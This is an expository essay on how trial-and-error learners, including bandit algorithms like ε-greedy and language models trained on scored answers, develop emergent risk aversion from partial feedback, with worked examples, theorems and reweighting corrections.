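# How learning systems acquire risk attitudes when they see only the outcome of the action they chose

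## The basic terms: risk attitude, feedback and calibration

Many machine-learning systems learn by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score usually covers only the action taken, so the system doesn't find out what the alternatives would have brought. This kind of training can make a system favour safe or risky options even though nobody specified that preference.

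The simplest example has two options. One always pays 0, and the other, the *symmetric gamble*, pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. A learner chooses between them a thousand times, sees only the payoffs of its own choices, and tries to collect as much as it can. Both options average 0, but whether the learner ends up favouring one depends on its algorithm. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) starts from this same choice and shows that one standard method drifts towards the sure 0, while small changes to how it tracks payoffs lead to an even split or a drift towards the gamble.

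### Actions, rewards and feedback

The standard model is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round the learner picks an *action*, also called an arm, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the action turned out. The learner's *policy* is the rule that assigns each action a probability based on what the learner has seen so far. In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), each action has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know, and each reward is drawn independently from it. The learner therefore has to spend some rounds exploring to find out what rewards the actions tend to give.

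With *partial feedback*, also called bandit feedback, the learner observes the reward of the action it chose and nothing else. With *complete feedback*, also called full-information or counterfactual feedback, it also observes what each unchosen action would have paid in that round. Two of Slivkins's examples show the contrast. A news site that shows a visitor one headline finds out whether the visitor clicked on it, and never finds out how another headline would have done. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up the day's change for every stock in the evening. (Usage varies a little. Slivkins keeps the word "partial" for cases in between, such as a shop that makes a sale and can infer that the customer would also have paid any lower price. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats "partial" and "bandit" feedback as synonyms.)

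Complete feedback gives the learner more information without changing the payoff it receives for its choice. In the protocol in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), the learner chooses an action, observes the payoffs of all actions, and receives the payoff of the one it chose. After a thousand rounds of the two-option example, a learner with complete feedback has seen a thousand draws from the gamble, whatever it chose, and their average is typically within a few hundredths of zero. A learner with partial feedback has seen one draw for each time it took the gamble, which could be nine hundred draws or three.

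Researchers usually grade such learners by *regret*, which Hartline defines as the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's own total, all divided by the number of rounds. A good algorithm drives this figure towards zero. But regret is nearly useless for detecting a risk attitude. Over a thousand rounds, a learner that always takes the sure 0, one that always gambles and one that chooses by coin toss all have the same expected regret, about 0.013 per round. An algorithm can therefore have excellent regret guarantees and still always choose the safe option, or always gamble.

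### Equal means, different spread

A learner's *risk attitude* is how it chooses between actions with the same expected payoff but different spread. The expected payoff is the average over many repetitions, while the *realised outcome* is what happened on one occasion. Haupt and Narayanan define risk attitudes for algorithms. An algorithm is *risk-neutral* if, as the rounds accumulate, it chooses actions of equal expected payoff with equal probability. It is *risk-averse* if the action with less spread becomes the more probable choice, and perfectly risk-averse if the probability of choosing the least risky action tends to 1. It is *risk-seeking* if the action with more spread becomes the more probable choice.

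These probabilities are taken across repetitions of the whole experiment. If half of an algorithm's runs settle on the sure 0 and the other half settle on the gamble, the algorithm counts as risk-neutral, although no single run looks indifferent.

"Less spread-out" needs a definition too. Variance is the obvious candidate, but Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, argued for something else. They took two options with the same mean and asked when one is riskier. Three descriptions turned out to pick out the same pairs:

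- the riskier option is the other one plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever the other option pays;
- the riskier option results from moving probability out of the middle and into the tails;
- every decision-maker with a concave utility function (one for whom each extra unit is worth less than the last) prefers the other option.

Economists say that the less risky option has *second-order stochastic dominance* over the riskier one, and call the riskier one a mean-preserving spread. An option can have higher variance without being riskier in this sense. Second-order stochastic dominance also leaves some pairs of options unranked. It easily ranks the symmetric gamble as riskier than the sure 0, because the gamble is the sure 0 plus noise.

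Wins and losses come equally often in the symmetric gamble, so it doesn't show how a difference in their frequency affects learning. The *skewed gamble* pays +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, and the alternative is again a sure 0. Its mean is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. It is riskier than the symmetric gamble by the criterion of Rothschild and Stiglitz, because it is the symmetric gamble with each +1 win replaced by a ticket that pays +9 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The ticket pays 1 on average, so the replacement adds only noise.

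| Option | Mean | Variance | Chance of doing worse than 0 | Sure amount of equal value if utility is √(1 + payoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric gamble | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Skewed gamble | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

A learner that samples the skewed gamble sees mostly losses. With probability 0.35, its first ten tries contain no win at all.

The last column of the table shows economists' usual account of risk aversion, in which caution comes from a concave utility function. With the square-root function, the symmetric gamble is worth the same as a certain loss of 0.5. Many economists equate concavity with risk aversion. Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, points out that the two coincide only within expected-utility theory, and she defines risk aversion by people's choices instead. A weakly risk-averse person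 always prefers receiving a gamble's average outcome for certain to taking the gamble. A strongly risk-averse person also dislikes any mean-preserving spread of an option that is already risky.

Someone can prefer sure things to gambles and still not avoid every spread. In Cohen's example, one option nearly always pays plus or minus 1,000, with one chance in a thousand of winning 2 million and the same chance of losing it. The other option pays 0 in 996 cases out of 1,000 and otherwise wins or loses 2 million. The second option is a spread of the first, yet Cohen thinks many people who like sure things would choose it. This combination of preferences is inconsistent with expected-utility theory.

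Stefansson and Bradley (2019), in *What is risk aversion?*, report the philosophical criticism that the orthodox account conflates two attitudes. In Cohen's version, which goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, these are how much a person values further wealth under certainty and how that person responds to risk.

Only the definition by choices applies to all learning algorithms, since many of them contain no utility function. A learner that avoids the symmetric gamble is risk-averse towards it, whether or not it values the second unit of reward less than the first. Cohen notes that some decision-makers accept some risks and refuse others, so no single label fits them. A learner could likewise avoid the symmetric gamble and take the skewed one, so one test doesn't establish its attitude to all gambles.

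### Designed and emergent attitudes

Sometimes a designer wants caution and writes it into the goal. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, give the example of a medical treatment that works best on average but has bad side effects for some patients, where a steadier treatment may be preferable. Their learner looks for the action with the smallest value of

σ² − ρμ,

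where μ is the action's mean reward, σ² its variance and ρ a number that sets how much risk the designer will accept in exchange for return. At ρ = 0 the learner minimises variance. As ρ grows, the problem approaches ordinary maximisation of the average. The sure 0 and the two gambles all have μ = 0, so their scores are just their variances, 0, 1 and 9, and the sure 0 wins at any finite ρ. This is a *designed* risk attitude: anyone can read it off the formula.

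An *emergent* risk attitude results from how the system learns rather than from anything written into its objective. ε-greedy, the standard method in Haupt and Narayanan's paper, can produce one. It records the average reward from each action so far. In most rounds it takes the action with the highest average, and with a small probability ε it takes an action at random. These rules take no account of the spread of rewards. Yet Haupt and Narayanan prove that, if ε fades to zero slowly enough, the probability of choosing the sure 0 over the symmetric gamble tends to 1. The cause is *sampling bias*, also called the hot stove effect. The method tries an action less often when its average looks bad, so an underestimate persists.

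Ties are useful mainly for detecting a risk attitude, since when two options have the same average reward, a steady preference between them must come from something else. In Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, ε-greedy kept avoiding a risky action for a long time even when that action had a strictly higher average reward. The effect is therefore not limited to exact ties, which are rare outside examples and where a preference arguably does no harm.

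### Three meanings of calibration

A learner has *value calibration* when its estimated payoffs match the true average payoffs. It has *confidence calibration* when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. It has *attitude calibration* when the risk attitude it learns and shows in its behaviour matches the one implied by the training objective or intended by the designer.

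Suppose a learner has watched the skewed gamble for ten thousand rounds and correctly estimates an average payoff of about 0 and a 90% chance of a loss. It then takes the sure 0 every time, because its choice rule favours the option more likely to come out ahead in the next round. Its beliefs are accurate, but its risk attitude is wrong if the designer cared only about expected payoff. The same behaviour is fine if the designer wanted a cautious system. A different learner might store only the running average and, when asked for the odds, assume that wins and losses are equally likely. It would still estimate the average payoff correctly, but its stated 50% chance of a loss would be far too low.

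Conversely, a learner can have the intended risk attitude even though its payoff estimates are wrong. One of the modified algorithms that Haupt and Narayanan study uses payoff estimates that remain biased, but under suitable conditions it chooses a sure payoff and a gamble with the same mean equally often. When they removed the bias in a simulation, the learner became risk-seeking, so even with only two actions, more accurate estimates don't guarantee the intended attitude.

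### How language models get their feedback

The same scheme applies to language models, with the prompt as the situation, a whole answer as the action, and the model as the policy. Two kinds of training matter most here, and they give the model different information.

In *reinforcement learning on scored answers*, the model generates an answer and a checker, such as a program that compares it with a known solution, assigns a reward. The training algorithm makes the answer more probable if its reward is above a baseline and less probable if it is below. A common version generates several answers to the same prompt and uses the *normalised advantage*, which is an answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for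 each of the others. The feedback is partial because only answers the model produces are scored. A model that never replies "I don't know" gets no evidence of what that reply would have earned. Generating a group of answers provides more feedback, but it is still incomplete because all the answers come from the model's current policy.

In *training on preference comparisons*, the model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. Developers then typically fit a *reward model*, which scores answers so that higher-scoring answers tend to win their comparisons. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the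 pairs. A comparison gives information about both answers, which is more than bandit feedback provides, but if the judge marks only the better answer, the size of the difference is lost. If the judge looks at realised outcomes, +9 against 0 then counts the same as +1 against 0.

A risk attitude can enter any of these systems by three routes. The first is the objective, which may include a penalty on variance. The second is the sample of experience, when the learner's own choices determine which outcomes it sees. The third is the update rule or the training signal, for example when a learner adjusts more after good surprises than after bad ones, or when the signal preserves the order of two outcomes but not their size. Behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish these routes. A learner that refuses the symmetric gamble may have an objective that penalises variance, may have stopped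 trying the gamble after a run of losses, or may count each loss double. Separating these explanations requires an intervention that changes one and holds the others fixed, such as showing the learner what the outcomes of its unchosen actions would have been.

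## How avoiding actions after bad outcomes makes a learner risk-averse

Suppose a learner has tried an action a few times and judges it by the average payoff it received. Because the sample is small, this estimate will usually be off. If it is too high, the learner takes the action again, collects more payoffs, and the average falls towards the true mean. If it is too low, the learner chooses other actions instead, and with partial feedback their outcomes can't correct the estimate. After a while, most of the overestimates have been corrected but the underestimates remain.

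*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives an everyday example. Someone tries a lecture series that is usually good, happens to hear a boring talk and never goes back, so they keep believing the series is bad. Someone who happens to hear the one brilliant talk in a dull series does go back, and soon learns that the series is dull.

This error makes a learner risk-averse because it starts only when payoffs vary. The sure 0 always yields 0, so no learner underestimates it, whereas an action with variable payoffs often looks worse than it is after the first few tries. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells the story behind the name "hot stove effect", in which Mark Twain's cat sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided even cold ones.

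### The symmetric gamble with two draws

Let a learner draw the symmetric gamble once, and draw again only if the first result was +1. Half the time the first result is −1, the learner stops, and its final average is −1. Otherwise it draws again and ends with an average of 0 or +1, each with an overall probability of 1/4. The expected final average is

½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (+1) = −¼.

A learner that draws twice regardless ends at −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its expected average is 0.

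Every draw in this example is fair. Out of a thousand such learners, about 500 stop after losing 1, 250 have a win and a loss, and 250 have two wins. Together they make 1,500 draws, and their payoffs sum to zero. The bias appears when each learner divides its total payoff by its own number of draws. The first draw makes up the learner's whole average if it loses but only half if it wins, because the learner then draws again.

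Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a general formula for an action's average:

bias = −Cov(average, number of draws) / expected number of draws.

In the example, the covariance is 3/8 and the expected number of draws is 1.5, which gives −1/4 again. The covariance is zero if the results don't influence the number of draws. A learner that flips a coin to decide whether to draw a second time also makes 1.5 draws on average but has no bias, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the bias.

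Rich and Gureckis found the same contrast in a simulation. Their simulated learner met options with several features and decided whether to approach or avoid each one. When it received feedback only on the options it approached, it went on avoiding some good ones. When it received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected trials, it did not. (Payoffs in that simulation contained no noise, and the trap came from the learner's habit of attending to too few features, so this is a relative of the hot stove effect and not a direct test of it.)

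The skewed gamble does worse under the two-draw rule. Nine in ten learners lose on the first draw and stop, and the expected average is −0.45. Allowing more draws doesn't help if a single loss still ends them. A learner that keeps drawing the symmetric gamble until its first loss has an expected average of 1 − 2 ln 2, or about −0.39, and every such learner eventually stops. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, similarly explains why people take fewer risks as they gain experience. The longer they have been choosing, the more likely they are to have already had the bad experience that puts them off.

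### From March's simulations to a formal theory

The organisation theorist James March argued in *Learning to be risk averse* (1996) that learning alone can produce caution. He simulated learners that repeated what had worked, and they tended to avoid risk when payoffs were gains and to seek it when payoffs were losses.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the effect and argued that any process that reproduces success, including competitive selection among organisations, is biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. These include risky alternatives and new ones. As a remedy, they propose less efficient learning. A learner that adapts slowly or imprecisely, or that forgets, takes more risks and tries more new things. In the two-draw example, a learner that overlooks half of its first losses and draws again has a bias of −1/8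 instead of −1/4. However, Denrell and March point out that such a learner also persists longer with alternatives that really are poor.

Denrell (2007), in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*, turned the simulations into a formal theory, with three results that matter here.

A risk-neutral decision-maker may come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble of equal expected value even when it follows an optimal learning policy. Suppose a learner has four rounds, and in each it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays +1 or −1. It wants the highest expected total, but it doesn't know the chance of winning and starts out regarding every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its best policy is to gamble in the first round, since it may discover that the gamble is a good option. After a loss it should switch to the sure 0 for good, because another gamble now has an expected payoff of −1/3 and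 too few rounds remain for what it might learn to make up for that. After a win it should continue, and quit only if it loses the next two rounds.

Suppose the gamble is actually the fair one. Half of the learners stop gambling after round one and another eighth stop after round three, so only 3/8 gamble in the last round. The learner's policy earns the highest possible average across the options it thought it might face. The learner has no distaste for risk and makes no error in reasoning.

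If the gamble is skewed so that its rare outcomes are very bad and its common ones mildly good, learners can become risk-seeking, because most of them start with a good impression of it. Complete feedback, which includes the payoffs of options the learner did not choose (Denrell's "foregone payoffs"), also increases risk taking. Denrell describes this as consistent with experiments of the time, though Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found that their typical participant did not become risk-averse in the first place.

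Both results are easy to calculate for a much cruder learner than the paper's, one that remembers only the latest outcome it saw from the gamble. It gambles with probability 0.8 if that outcome was a win and 0.2 if it was a loss, so its next gamble comes an average of 1.25 rounds after a win and 5 rounds after a loss. With the symmetric gamble, wins and losses are equally common, so the learner gambles once every 3.125 rounds on average, or 32% of the time. With complete feedback, it sees a new outcome every round and gambles half the time. The table also includes the skewed gamble and its mirror image, which pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1.

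| Gamble, against a sure 0 | Share of rounds gambling, partial feedback | Share of rounds gambling, complete feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 32% | 50% |
| Skewed (rare large win) | 22% | 26% |
| Mirror image (rare large loss) | 62% | 74% |

The learner seeks risk in the last row even though the mean is still 0. Complete feedback increases risk taking in every row, but it produces an even split only for the symmetric gamble. Even with complete feedback, this learner reacts to whether it won and ignores how much. In the last row, complete feedback moves it further from neutrality.

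### When a bad impression only shrinks the sample

A learner with a poor opinion of an action may still take it sometimes. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of one university may hire a few from another when too few of its preferred candidates accept. Denrell (2024) uses this example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* and asks whether the bias persists when a bad impression only makes the learner try the action less often.

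In his theorem, the learner first observes k payoffs, with average x̄₁, from an action whose true mean payoff is u. It then observes n more, where n is at least 1 and depends on x̄₁. The expected average of all the payoffs is below u if n strictly increases with x̄₁, and above u if n strictly decreases with x̄₁. The payoffs can have any distribution with a mean.

The proof needs only one quantity, the weight of the first sample in the final average, w = k / (k + n). The later payoffs have mean u whatever came before, so for a given start the expected final average is

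u + w(x̄₁ − u).

Averaging over all possible starts gives u + Cov(w, x̄₁). A good start leads to a larger second sample and so a smaller w, which makes the covariance negative and puts the expected average below u.

Suppose a learner facing the symmetric gamble draws once, then draws once more after a loss or three more times after a win. The expected average of its draws is −1/2 if the first is a loss and +1/4 if it is a win, so the overall expectation is −1/8. This is half the bias of the learner that stops outright, and it arises even though this learner samples again after either outcome.

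Denrell's example uses normally distributed payoffs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it isn't. An initial average of +1 shrinks to an expected final average of 1/6, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across all initial averages, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with an average below zero. Another theorem extends the result to learners that give recent payoffs more weight.

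The direction of the bias depends on which results lead to more sampling. For example, a laboratory that repeats a test only when the first reading is poor, and then averages the readings, will report results that are too good.

### Why most Bayesian learners still end up pessimistic

Most learners can end up with low estimates of an action even if they give a small sample less weight than a large one, which a plain average does not do. A *Bayesian* learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good the action might be, and revises it by the rules of probability, so a small sample changes it only a little. Denrell proves that the average belief of such learners is unbiased. Denrell also proves that when the prior and the payoffs are both normal and good impressions lead to larger samples, more than half of the learners end up below the prior mean.

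The learner from the four-round problem shows how both can be true. Suppose many such learners each face a different gamble, with chances of winning spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each learner draws once, and draws again only after a win.

| Results seen | Share of learners | Believed average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| Win, then loss | 1/6 | 0 |
| Win, then win | 1/3 | +1/2 |

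The learners' beliefs average exactly 0, the prior mean, but half of the learners are below it and only a third are above. Those who lost have seen only one draw, so their beliefs stay fairly close to the prior. Those who won have seen two, and a second win can move their beliefs further from it. The average is still 0 because the optimists, though fewer, are further from 0 on average than the pessimists.

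The average must be correct because a Bayesian learner's current belief equals the expected value of its later belief, however it decides how many draws to take. If it expected the next results to make it more pessimistic, it would already be more pessimistic.

Denrell applies the sampling rule from his earlier illustration to actions with normally distributed true means. He finds that 53.4% of Bayesian learners end up with a negative belief when payoffs have variance 1, and 57.7% when the variance is 5. He describes this as most learners underestimating the action, but a negative belief here is one below the average of the prior, and some of these learners are right because their action really is below average.

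Beliefs are also unbiased only on average across all the actions the prior covers. If every learner in the table faced the fair gamble, the average belief would be −1/24 instead of 0. If they all drew twice regardless of the first outcome, the average would be 0, so the shortfall comes from the sampling rule. For an action far from the prior mean, Bayesian beliefs lean towards the prior even when the sample size is fixed. In Denrell's example, the action is worth 5, the prior is centred on 0, and the expected belief after one observation is 2.5.

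### What makes the bias larger, and when it fades

The bias grows with the spread of the payoffs. When Denrell raises the standard deviation in his illustration from 1 to 5, the expected average falls from −0.141 to −0.705, five times as far below zero. The wider spread makes the errors bigger but hardly changes the share of learners with a negative average. A learner comparing two noisy actions with the same mean payoff will therefore tend to undervalue the noisier one more.

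More sampling shrinks the bias. If Denrell's learner took 1,000 further draws after a good start and 100 after a bad one, his formula would give a bias of −0.005. But the bias vanishes only if the learner keeps returning to the action and giving weight to its old payoffs, and many algorithms don't do both.

A *greedy* learner, which always takes the action with the best average so far, may never return to an action that starts badly. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) simulated learners choosing among three actions with mean payoffs of 2, 1.5 and 1. Under the greedy rule, the bias in the estimate for the best action levelled off instead of going to zero, because in some runs the best action started badly and the learner got stuck on an inferior one. Under an *upper confidence bound* rule, which adds a bonus for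 actions tried only a few times, this bias quickly disappeared. The inferior actions could stay underestimated for a long time under both rules.

Other learners keep returning to the risky action but forget its earlier outcomes. The forgetful learner in the earlier example never gives up the symmetric gamble, yet in 80% of rounds the outcome it remembers is a loss. More gradual forgetting has a similar effect. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and colleagues, 2022) restates a condition from *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* for a standard model of this kind. After each payoff, the learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards that payoff. It chooses by the softmax rule, which makes the action with the higher estimate more probable, and increasingly so as a parameter β rises. One action always pays 1, and the other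 pays a normally distributed amount with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.

In the long run, this learner prefers the sure 1, the worse option, whenever α(β + 1) is greater than 2. At α = 0.5 and β = 4, it takes the better option in only about a third of rounds. It never stops sampling the better option, but because α is fixed, its estimate always depends mostly on the last few payoffs, so a short run of bad luck can make it avoid that option at any time. If updating is slow enough or choice is random enough, α(β + 1) falls below 2 and the learner favours the better option. When the two options have equal means, the risky one has no extra half point to offset the noise, and the same model is risk-averse at every positive α and β.

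### Value calibration

A learner's value estimates are least accurate for the actions it has stopped using, and these errors are hard to notice because they no longer affect its payoffs. Nie and colleagues prove that, under common rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy, the average of each action's observed outcomes is, in expectation, at or below the action's true mean. The two are equal only if the action's own outcomes don't affect how often the learner takes it.

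The result that a learner's estimates are low on average concerns an action picked in advance and examined at a time fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues show that the estimate can instead be too high on average when someone looks at the action that came out best. Suppose a learner draws once from each of two gambles that pay +1 or −1 with equal probability, then selects the one that did better. The selected gamble has shown a +1 in three cases out of four, so its observed average is +0.5 in expectation, although its true mean is 0. Shin and colleagues also prove that an upper confidence bound algorithm that stops once one action is clearly ahead overestimates that action's payoff on average. A developer who relies on the estimated payoff of the winning action may therefore find that it pays less in use.

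Bayesian updating corrects a learner's value estimates on average over the gambles it might face, but it doesn't make the learner's choices risk-neutral. The four-round learner still refuses the fair gamble in five out of eight last rounds. With complete feedback, it would see the gamble's outcome even when it refused, so it would enter the last round with three outcomes to judge by. Most of those outcomes would be wins half of the time, so it would gamble half of the time.

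## Risk aversion in bandit algorithms and two ways to remove it

ε-greedy keeps trying every action now and then, so even an action that has done badly goes on producing new evidence. One might expect this to prevent the risk aversion that comes from abandoning actions after bad luck, but Haupt and Narayanan prove that the algorithm still ends up avoiding the symmetric gamble almost completely.

### The algorithm and the theorem

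ε-greedy stores two numbers for each action: how often it has taken the action, and the average reward it received. Round t then goes as follows.

1. With probability 1 − ε_t, the algorithm takes the action with the highest average, breaking ties at random. This is an *exploitation* step.
2. With probability ε_t, it takes an action at random from the whole set, which includes the current favourite. This is an *exploration* step.
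3. It observes the reward and updates the average of the action it took.

With two actions, it therefore takes the one with the lower average with probability ε_t/2.

The theorem requires exploration to fade, so that ε_t tends to 0, but slowly enough that ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … is infinite. A rate of 1/t satisfies both conditions. On average, the learner then explores about 7.5 times in the first thousand rounds and 14.4 times in the first million, and this number grows without limit. A rate of 1/t² fades too fast, because the learner would explore fewer than two times on average, however long it ran. ε-greedy needs the same two conditions to find the best action reliably. If exploration never faded, the learner would keep wasting rounds on bad actions, but if it stopped too early, the learner could get stuck on an inferior one.

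The theorem also requires that one action pay a fixed amount and that no other action have a higher mean. The other actions' payoffs must be symmetric around their means. They must also be either continuous or, as in the symmetric gamble, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under these conditions, the probability that ε-greedy takes the sure action tends to 1. The theorem does not cover the skewed gamble because its payoffs are not symmetric.

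### A random walk that almost stops below zero

Against a sure 0, only the sign of the gamble's average matters, and this is also the sign of the gamble's running total. Haupt and Narayanan's proof follows this total, which they call the *advantage walk*. When the total is above zero, the learner takes the gamble with probability 1 − ε_t/2, so the total moves in nearly every round. When it is below zero, the learner takes the gamble with probability ε_t/2, and the total hardly moves. Each step is fair on both sides, but the walk is fast above zero and very slow below it. (With complete feedback, it would move in every round on both sides.)

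The learner can take a very long time to return to the gamble after the total falls below zero. If ε_t = 1/t and the total falls below zero in round 100, the learner has an even chance of not trying the gamble again until about round 400, and the next try may bring another loss. If the total falls below zero in round 10,000, round 400 becomes about round 40,000.

The behavior of a purely greedy learner, with ε_t = 0 throughout, is easier to calculate. It keeps choosing the gamble while the total is positive, tosses a coin when the total is zero, and never chooses the gamble again once the total is negative. For the symmetric gamble, the chance that the total has never fallen below zero after 10 pulls is 252/1024, or about 0.25. The table also covers the skewed gamble.

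| Pulls of the gamble | Still willing to gamble, symmetric | Still willing to gamble, skewed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 10% |
| 100 | 8% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.8% |

Of a thousand greedy learners offered ten pulls of the symmetric gamble, about 754 quit along the way, each exactly 1 down. The other 246 are about 3 up on average, so the group breaks even. A learner quits once its total is negative, however small the loss, and with enough pulls every learner quits.

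The proof of the theorem uses the same fact. Suppose the total is positive in some late round. It probably last crossed zero long ago, because unlimited exploration spreads the walk out and rarely leaves it near zero. The total has been positive ever since, so the learner has taken the gamble in nearly every round. The total must therefore have stayed above zero through a long series of fair steps. For continuous symmetric payoffs, the chance of this over n steps is about 1/√(πn), which tends to 0. A negative total does not require so many steps on one side of zero, because the walk may have taken only a few steps since it crossed.

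Meanwhile, the learner's average for the gamble converges to the true mean of 0, because the learner takes the gamble infinitely often. But in most runs the average is slightly negative at any given time, and the algorithm's greedy choice depends only on which average is higher. ε-greedy therefore achieves value calibration in the long run, but not attitude calibration if the designer cared only about expected payoff.

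### What the simulations add

Haupt and Narayanan ran simulations with ε_t = 1/t and 100 runs per setting. In the first simulation, the learner chose between a sure 0, a payoff drawn uniformly from [−0.5, 0.5] and one drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. It quickly settled on the sure 0, as the theorem predicts. It also came to prefer a sure 0.5 to a payoff drawn from [−1, 2], which has the same mean.

In another simulation, which tested an asymmetric payoff, the learner chose between a sure 10 and an exponentially distributed reward, and it again chose the sure option. This result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the two means as equal but gives the exponential distribution a rate of 10, which would make its mean 0.1 and the sure option better on average.

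When no option had a certain payoff, the learner was only partly risk-averse. With payoffs drawn from [−0.25, 0.25], [−0.5, 0.5] and [−1, 1], it chose the narrowest range most often and the widest least often, but it didn't abandon the wider ones. This is probably because unlucky draws can make any option look worse than it is, including the safest, so the learner sometimes avoids that one too.

The simulation that matters most in practice gave the risky action a higher mean. Its payoffs came from [−1, 1.2], which average 0.1, and the alternative was again a sure 0. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), a later version of the work, reports that the learner still chose the sure 0 more than half the time after 1,000 rounds. A purely greedy learner would do worse, permanently abandoning the better action in about four runs out of five. ε-greedy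 eventually finds the better action because it never stops exploring and the positive mean gradually raises the total, but its long-run guarantee doesn't indicate how long this takes.

The later paper also points out that the noise can come from measuring the payoff rather than from the payoff itself. A shopping site might have two products that suit a customer equally well, but measure the match more accurately for one of them. ε-greedy would favour that product. Haupt and Narayanan suggest that this could benefit a platform's own brand or established sellers, and that a lender's algorithm could similarly turn down applicants whose credit histories vary more. They derive these effects from the model and do not test them on data from a platform or a lender.

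### Correction one: weighting rare choices more heavily

If the trouble is a walk that moves too slowly below zero, one remedy is to make its rare steps there larger. Haupt and Narayanan's *Reweighted ε-greedy* divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose the action in that round. Its estimate for action a is

(1/N_a) × Σ r_s / √π_s,

where N_a is the number of times the learner has taken the action, r_s is the reward in round s, π_s is the probability of choosing the action in that round, and the sum covers the rounds in which the learner took it. In lending, this gives extra weight to loans that the algorithm made although it was inclined to refuse.

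For the symmetric gamble, the square root makes the variance per round the same for every π. A round adds variance only if the learner takes the gamble, which happens with probability π. The squared step size is then (1/√π)² = 1/π, so the variance per round is π × 1/π = 1. The walk now spreads equally fast on both sides of zero.

The more common correction is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which divides by π itself. It gives an unbiased estimate, because an action with mean μ contributes π × μ/π = μ per round on average. The usual version divides the weighted sum by the number of rounds, but Haupt and Narayanan divide it by N_a. When the alternative is a sure 0, the learner makes the same choices either way, because only the sign of the estimate matters. In their simulation with payoffs from [−1, 1], this correction made the learner risk-seeking.

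With exploration fixed at ε = 0.02, the learner takes the symmetric gamble with probability 0.99 when the total is above zero and 0.01 when it is below.

| Weight on each reward | Step size below zero | Variance per round above zero | Variance per round below zero | Long-run share of learners favouring the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 1/√π | 10 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
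| 1/π | 100 | 1.01 | 100 | 91% |

The last column follows from the gamble being fair, which means the weighted total must average zero across many learners. The total's typical distance from zero on each side is proportional to the square root of the variance per round on that side. With the plain average, learners above zero are about ten times as far from it as those below, so there must be about a tenth as many of them. With weights of 1/π, the proportions are reversed. A single win after a long absence counts for 100 and lifts the total far above zero, where each later loss subtracts only about 1. The estimate is unbiased across learners, but most learners' estimates are slightly too high and a minority are far too low.

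Reweighting needs plenty of exploration. The proof of risk neutrality covers two actions with mean 0, one of which always gives a reward of 0, and an exploration rate of t^(−1/2 + κ), with κ between 0 and 1/2. (The theorem prints the exponent as 1/2 + κ, which would give probabilities above 1, but the appendix has the minus sign.) In the simulations, a rate of t^(−0.49) produced an even split, while with a rate of 1/t the learner still favoured the safe action.

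Exploration must not become so rare that a single draw can decide the sign of the weighted total. After 10,000 rounds, the total is typically about 100 away from zero. If the exploration rate falls as t^(−0.49), an exploratory draw of the gamble counts for about 13 at that point, so the total reflects many draws. If the rate falls as 1/t, the draw counts for about 141, which is more than the typical total, and the learner will have made only about five exploratory draws of the gamble, too few for good and bad luck to balance out.

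With three actions, the method can fail even with enough exploration. One example is a choice between a sure 0 and two independent symmetric gambles. Reweighting makes each gamble's total equally likely to be above or below zero. The sure 0 then looks best only when both totals are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, whereas a risk-neutral learner, as defined here, would choose it a third of the time. The method fails because the variance calculation only makes each gamble as likely to beat the sure 0 as to lose to it, which is enough for two actions but not for three.

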